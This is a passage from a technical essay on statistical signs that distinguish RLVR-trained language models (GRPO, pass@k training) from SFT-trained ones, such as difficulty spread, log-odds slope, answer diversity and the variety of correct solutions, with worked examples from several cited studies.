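The sampling noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. If a problem really does better or worse than the curve predicts, both differences tend to have the same sign, which makes their product positive.

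The spread was about 0.25 for all four GRPO models and 0.18 for the SFT model. A spread of 0.25 would result, for example, if half the problems with the same base success rate ended up at 45% and half at 95%. When Yang compared a base model with itself in the 32k test, the spread was only about 0.02. A large spread is therefore good evidence of training, but not of RLVR in particular.

The gap between 0.25 and 0.18 doesn't provide a usable threshold either. In the 32k test, the spread was about 0.10 for DeepScaleR, AceReason and Skywork-OR1 and 0.16 for ProRL, all lower than the SFT model's spread. These models have different base models and were tested on different problems, but an examiner with an unfamiliar model would face the same difficulty. The amount of training also matters. A model that hasn't changed has no spread, and Yang's SFT model may have changed less than the GRPO models.

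Pass@k training should produce a smaller spread than GRPO. If one of two equally difficult problems improves and the other gets harder, the harder one gets more weight in later updates. This should help it catch up as long as the rollout groups still contain correct responses. If this inference is right, the spread moves towards the SFT value.

### The slope of trained against base log-odds

The log-odds of success are log[p/(1 − p)]. An examiner can plot each problem's log-odds under the trained model against its log-odds under the base model and fit a line. A slope above 1 means training widened the differences in difficulty between problems, and a slope below 1 means it narrowed them.

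For the controlled models, Yang fitted a flexible curve and measured its average slope between the 20th and 80th percentiles of base difficulty. The slope was 1.88 for GRPO with groups of 4, 1.99 with groups of 16, and 1.39 for SFT. If the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 50%, their odds differ ninefold. A slope of 1.39 would widen this to 21-fold, and a slope of 1.99 to 79-fold.

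The gap in slope between GRPO and SFT was 0.50 for groups of 4 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.86) and 0.60 for groups of 16 (0.35 to 1.02). Changing the group size or weakening the KL penalty tenfold moved the GRPO slope by at most 0.11. The slope therefore clearly separates GRPO from SFT when both models start from the same checkpoint and the examiner samples them the same way.

The slope is hard to interpret without a matched SFT model. Yang also fitted a straight line over the full range of difficulty. Increasing the number of responses from 128 to 256 for the base model and from 64 to 256 for the trained models raised the SFT slope from 0.93 to 1.37. The slope for GRPO with groups of 4 rose from 1.67 to 2.08, so the gap between them hardly changed. Raising the GRPO model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased its slope from 1.67 to 2.40. In the 32k test, DeepScaleR, AceReason and Skywork-OR1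 had slopes between 1.16 and 1.24, below the SFT model's 1.37.

The slope also partly reflects the spread. A single line fitted to both the hard problems that improved and the few that fell almost to zero is steeper than the average change. When Yang allowed problems of equal base difficulty to have different outcomes, the slopes fell to 0.85 and 0.93 for GRPO and 0.83 for SFT, and most of the original gap between the two methods disappeared.

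Because pass@k training emphasizes hard problems, it should also give a lower slope than GRPO. The slope could even be lower than after SFT, which would be a possible sign of pass@k training, but this prediction is untested.

### Distinct answers and modal share

The number of distinct answers is the number of different final answers among a fixed number of responses to a problem. The modal answer share is the fraction of responses that give the most frequent answer. An examiner can compute both without knowing the correct answer. Yang measured them with 256 responses per problem:

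| | Base model | GRPO (four models) | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers per problem | 18.2 | 4.0–4.4 | 8.6 |
| Modal answer share | 51% | 83–85% | 69% |

Both GRPO and SFT narrowed the range of answers, although Yang describes them as moving in opposite directions, so a decline in distinct answers shows only that training happened. The size of the decline distinguishes GRPO from SFT here, and the four GRPO models are very similar despite their different settings. But with only one SFT model, we don't know how far a longer SFT run would narrow the answers.

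Accuracy could explain much of the difference. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, its modal answer share on that problem must be at least 90%. GRPO raised the modal share by 32 to 34 points over the base model, and SFT raised it by 18. Pass@1 on Yang's 3,000 problems rose by 23 points for GRPO with groups of 8 and by 12 for SFT, so in both cases the modal share rose about one and a half points for every point of pass@1.

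A fairer comparison would use an earlier GRPO checkpoint with the same pass@1 as the SFT model. Another would compare equal numbers of wrong responses from each model on problems that both solve equally often. If GRPO still gave fewer distinct wrong answers, higher accuracy couldn't be the reason.

Within a single RLVR model, wrong answers are more concentrated on some problems than on others. DeepScaleR gave a median of 12 distinct answers on its 33 locked problems, compared with a median of 27 on 45 similarly difficult problems that it sometimes solved. It is unknown whether an SFT model would show the same contrast.

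The number of distinct answers also depends on how the examiner counts them. Yang counted the answer strings extracted from the responses, so 1/2 and 0.5 could count as different answers. A model that learned to write answers in one standard form would appear to have fewer distinct answers. Merging equivalent answers would avoid this.

Rewarding agreement between responses can also narrow the range of answers. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards a response for matching the majority of its rollout group. As accuracy collapsed, the number of distinct answers fell quickly, until the model gave the same final answer to entire batches of problems. They avoided the collapse by rewarding answers in proportion to their frequency and excluding the answer tokens from the updates. A high modal share combined with falling accuracy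 could therefore indicate that training rewarded agreement instead of correctness.

### Answer diversity after pass@k training

Chen, Qin and colleagues measured the ratio of distinct answers among wrong responses to maze problems during both ordinary and pass@k training. The ratio stayed level during ordinary training, while pass@k training led the model to give more varied answers when it was unsure.

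The level ratio under ordinary training doesn't contradict Yang's results, because Yang counted correct answers as well as wrong ones. As a model becomes more accurate, it can give fewer distinct answers overall even if its wrong answers stay just as varied.

Accuracy can also distort the ratio used by Chen, Qin and colleagues, if they divided the number of different wrong answers by the number of wrong responses. Suppose a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. Thirty wrong responses would contain 9.6 different answers on average, a ratio of 0.32, while three would contain 2.7, a ratio of 0.90. Pass@k training made the model far more accurate on mazes than ordinary training did, so the ratio could have risen even if the range of wrong answers stayed the same.

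Chen, Qin and colleagues also measured entropy on puzzle problems. It fell to a low value during ordinary training but stayed fairly high during pass@k training and rose from around step 200. This supports the view that pass@k training preserves variety, but entropy can also rise because the model varies its wording while its final answers stay the same.

These results compare pass@k training with ordinary RLVR, not with SFT. Judging by the update weights, a pass@k-trained model would probably have more distinct answers and a lower modal share than a GRPO model from the same base. This is because pass@k training does little to replace the remaining wrong answers on problems the model already solves half the time. If the modal share were around 70% instead of GRPO's 83–85%, an examiner using Yang's figures would probably mistake the model for an SFT model.

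The difference may be easier to detect on the hardest problems, because pass@k training, unlike SFT, gets no signal from a problem when every sampled response is wrong. A pass@k-trained model might therefore still repeat the same wrong answer on problems its base model rarely solves, even if its average modal share is similar to an SFT model's. Testing this would require comparing the wrong answers that pass@k-trained and SFT models from the same base give on those problems.

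## Are the correct solutions themselves still less varied?

Pass@k training probably leaves a model's correct solutions to a problem almost as alike as ordinary RLVR does, since neither objective rewards a second way of solving it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports the most direct comparison, in which correct solutions were only about 3% more varied after pass@k training than after GRPO. Low variety among correct solutions could still be a sign of RLVR after the pass@k curves stop crossing. But this variety is harder to measure than variety among final answers, and training that rewards it directly can raise it above the base model's level.

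### What the curve leaves out

Suppose two models each solve a problem in 20% of attempts. Model A uses the same method whenever it succeeds. Model B succeeds by a hundred different methods, each in 0.2% of attempts.

| Attempts k | pass@k, both models | Correct methods found by A, on average | Correct methods found by B, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
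| 64 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 512 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 64.1 |

Pass@k depends only on the success rate, so the two curves are identical. If the problem has one correct answer, final answers don't distinguish the models either, because all hundred methods reach it.

### Why neither objective favours variety

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* contains a short proof that ordinary RLVR is indifferent to this kind of variety. Let Y⁺ be the set of correct responses to a problem x. The expected reward is the total probability of those responses,

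Z = Σ π(y | x), summed over all y in Y⁺.

Z can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 for every model that gives only correct responses. Such a model is therefore optimal whether it always repeats one correct response, divides its probability evenly among all of them, or does something in between. The theorem concerns optimal models, but by the same sum, any two models with equal Z have the same expected reward.

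Pass@k also doesn't depend on how the model spreads probability among correct solutions. On this problem it equals 1 − (1 − Z)^k, where Z is the probability that a single sample is correct. This rises with Z and reaches 1 only when Z = 1, so the optimal models are exactly the same as for ordinary RLVR.

The updates don't distinguish between correct responses either. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) calculate a response's expected advantage when the reward depends on whether a set of n responses contains a success. If each response is correct with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − p)^n for a correct response and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(n−1) for a wrong one. With p = 0.2 and n = 8, these are +0.168 and −0.042. A correct response has the same expected advantage whether its method is rare or common. The method also makes no difference to the closed-form advantages of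 Chen, Qin and colleagues, which depend only on k and the numbers of correct and wrong responses.

### How variety shrinks without an incentive

Indifference alone would leave the mix of correct solutions where it started. The narrowing comes from the feedback loop that Yuan and colleagues describe, in which solutions the model already gives often receive more of the update. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* analyses a simple model that has a separate score for every response. On average, one GRPO update changes the logarithm of the ratio between two correct solutions' probabilities by

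η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct response and K the size of the rollout group. If the first solution is already more likely, its lead grows, and it grows faster as the gap widens.

The effect can be large. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and a great many wrong responses share the remaining 0.7. Following the exact gradient in this simple model gives:

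| Success rate | Share of the first solution among correct responses | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 79% | 21% |
| 90% | 97% | 3% |

This calculation extends the paper's formula. It also applies to pass@k training, which on a single problem changes only the speed of learning, so pass@k and ordinary training produce the same mix of solutions at equal success rates. But pass@k training slows down earlier on a problem the model has begun to solve, so it might stop at a mix near 79 to 21 when ordinary training would continue to 97 to 3.

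In a toy experiment with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, GRPO reduced the variety of correct outputs even when all three started equally likely. One came to dominate in each of five runs, but which one varied. When the starting ratio was 4 to 2 to 1, the most likely output dominated every time, and the entropy of the mix fell to about 16% of its maximum. The total success rate remained high. A language model doesn't have a separate score for each solution, so an update that favors one solution can also make similar ones more likely, and the loss of variety may be slower or less complete.

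Unlike RLVR, SFT trains the model to reproduce the proportions of solutions in its training data. If a developer samples correct solutions from the base model once and trains on them, a model that fits the data perfectly will preserve a 2-to-1 mix of two solutions. RLVR draws new samples from the changed model at every step, so an imbalance at one step carries over into the next step's samples. This is some reason to expect more variety after SFT than after RLVR, even when both learn only from the model's own solutions. SFT loses this advantage if the data contains only one solution to each problem. Repeated rounds of self-training can also lose rare solutions, because each new data set may leave them out by chance.

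### Four ways to measure it

The available measures differ in how much access to the models they require.

| Measure | What the examiner needs | How length and temperature distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies among correct responses | Response texts, and a person or language model to sort them | Long responses are harder to sort, and a higher temperature brings out more strategies |
| Similarity between correct responses | Response texts | Long responses have more chances to overlap, and a lower temperature makes responses more alike |
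| Token entropy | Probabilities for the next token at each position | Routine text lowers the average per token, and so does a lower temperature |
| Likelihood under the base model | Response texts, and the base model's probability for each token | Total likelihood falls with length, and a lower temperature usually raises likelihood per token |

A count of strategies also depends on accuracy. If a model chooses evenly among four strategies, two correct responses contain 1.75 of them on average and six contain 3.3. A model that became more accurate would appear to have become more varied. A better statistic is the chance that two correct responses to a problem, picked at random, use the same strategy. If n_j of the m correct responses use strategy j, the estimate is

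Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / [m(m − 1)],

and its expected value doesn't depend on m. For models A and B above, the values are 1 and 0.01.

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, averaged over the positions in its responses. Most of that uncertainty can be about wording. If a solution includes 100 even choices between two synonyms and one even choice between two methods, the synonyms contribute 100 bits of entropy and the methods contribute one. A model that lost the second method would lose only about 1% of its entropy. Temperature has a far bigger effect. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduces the entropy of that choice from 0.47 bits to 0.17.

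The likelihood measure shows how probable the trained model's correct responses are under the base model. RLVR reinforces the model's own responses, so they should remain fairly likely under the base model, as Yue and colleagues found on two AIME problems. Pass@k training also reinforces the model's own responses and should give a similar result. Solutions learned from a stronger teacher would usually be less likely. The measure can therefore reveal solutions that came from outside the model, but it can't distinguish RLVR from SFT on the base model's own correct responses.

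### Variety after pass@k training

The method proposed in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, UCPO, gives the model a reason to keep its correct solutions varied. It maximises

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q),

where q is the model's distribution over correct responses, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ was 0.2 in training. The second term penalises an uneven mix. In practice, UCPO divides GRPO's total advantage for the correct responses in a group unequally, so that the less likely ones get more.

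Length can distort this division. At an average probability of 0.8 per token, 100 extra tokens make a response about five billion times less likely. Unless the developer corrects for length, nearly all the extra weight goes to the least likely correct response in the group, which is usually the longest, even if its method is common.

The experiments compare UCPO with GRPO and with the pass@k training of Chen, Qin and colleagues, using 10,000 mathematics problems. These are average scores on five tests, as pass@1 / pass@64 in per cent:

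| Starting model | GRPO | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 35.1 / 77.9 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

Pass@k training lowered pass@1 by five to seven points here, although Chen, Qin and colleagues had reported no such drop. The comparison omits the untrained models, so the scores can't show whether any curve crosses theirs.

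The paper also measures variety directly, as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct response that appear in none of the other correct responses to the same problem:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.150 | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.218 |
| AMC | 0.197 | 0.155 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.196 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.208 | 0.163 | 0.210 | 0.228 |
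| Average | 0.182 | 0.154 | 0.187 | 0.215 |

Pass@k training is barely ahead of GRPO on average and behind it on AMC, as expected from the indifference argument. UCPO is 18% ahead of GRPO.

Even the small lead of pass@k training may come from its lower accuracy. Suppose an expression appears in 10% of correct responses. The chance that no other correct response contains it is 81% when there are three correct responses and 5% when there are thirty. A model that succeeds less often will therefore score higher on this measure unless the comparison uses equal numbers of correct responses. The table also has no figures for a base model or an SFT model, so it supports only the narrower claim that pass@k training and GRPO have similar scores.

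The higher entropy that Chen, Qin and colleagues found during pass@k training doesn't contradict this, because token entropy also reflects differences in wording and is measured on wrong responses as well as correct ones. GRPO with an entropy bonus produced the least varied correct solutions in the table. In the toy experiment, an entropy bonus raised entropy partly by moving probability to wrong outputs.

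Developers can also control entropy during training. Chen, Qin and colleagues ranked problems by the average entropy of their sampled responses, then used ordinary advantages for the half with higher entropy and pass@k advantages for the rest. A model trained this way might have unremarkable overall entropy whether or not its correct solutions had become less varied.

Entropy may be more useful for comparing problems within one model. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* uses it to identify which problems a developer included in reinforcement learning. The examiner has the model answer a problem, asks it for a different line of reasoning, and compares the token entropy along the two responses. If the two patterns are very similar, the model has probably settled on one path for that problem, which suggests that the problem was in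 the training set. This method requires token probabilities and a list of candidate problems. Pass@k training might weaken the signal by keeping entropy high, but the model could still settle on one path for trained problems, since the objective doesn't prevent this.

### When training rewards variety directly

Some methods reward different final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that ordinary RLVR produced fewer distinct answers during training than the base model did in the same number of samples, even on problems RLVR had not yet solved. One of their remedies adds a bonus of 1/√N for an answer that training has already sampled N times, and another penalises repeated answers within a group of samples. Such training could erase the difference in distinct answers between an RLVR model and its base. It can't preserve different solutions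 to a problem with only one correct answer, because solutions with the same answer receive the same bonus. Song and colleagues also point out that trying many answers during training doesn't guarantee that the finished model's output will be varied.

Orney and colleagues instead reward a set of responses for using different strategies. Their objective multiplies the share of the n responses that are correct by the number of distinct strategies divided by n. A language model sorts the responses into strategies. Four correct responses that use the same method score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while two correct and two wrong responses that use four different methods score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Pass@4 would give both sets a score of 1. Under this objective, even a wrong response can receive a positive advantage if it adds a new strategy to the set.

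Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The base model had a higher pass@k than the GRPO model from k = 32 onward, while the pass@k of the model trained for variety rose more strongly with k. Under GRPO, the number of strategies among correct responses to a training problem began to fall after about 200 updates. It stayed level with a simple variety bonus added to each response's reward, and rose far above its starting value under the set objective. Since training began from the base model, this rise means that the correct responses became more varied than the base model's.

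The decline under GRPO is the more convincing of these results, because rising accuracy should have raised the count. The excess is less certain, because more correct responses would raise the count by themselves, and the same language model both sorted the responses for the reward and produced the count. The trained model may partly have learned to write in ways that this judge treats as different, a risk that Orney and colleagues acknowledge.

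Variety can also grow while the pass@k curve does not change. In a small student replication on programming problems, the number of strategies began to rise after about 200 updates, but pass@k was indistinguishable from GRPO's up to 256 attempts.

UCPO could also make correct solutions more varied than the base model's, because few base models divide their probability evenly among correct solutions. If a base model produces three correct solutions in a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1, two randomly chosen correct responses match 43% of the time. An even mix would lower that to 33%, and collapse onto one solution would raise it to 100%. An examiner should therefore look for a difference in either direction. Greater variety wouldn't identify reinforcement learning, however, since SFT on solutions from several teachers could also give a model methods that its base rarely used.

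Problems with many correct answers would make the test much simpler, because a program can count the different answers without a judge or token probabilities. In another experiment, Orney and colleagues asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model for any pair (x, y) that satisfies an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. GRPO quickly settled on a single successful strategy, while the set objective found more than five times as many. These models had trained on the task itself, so it is still an open question whether RLVR on ordinary mathematics problems would also narrow a model's answers to such equations. The drop in variety that Song and colleagues observed on unsolved problems makes that plausible.
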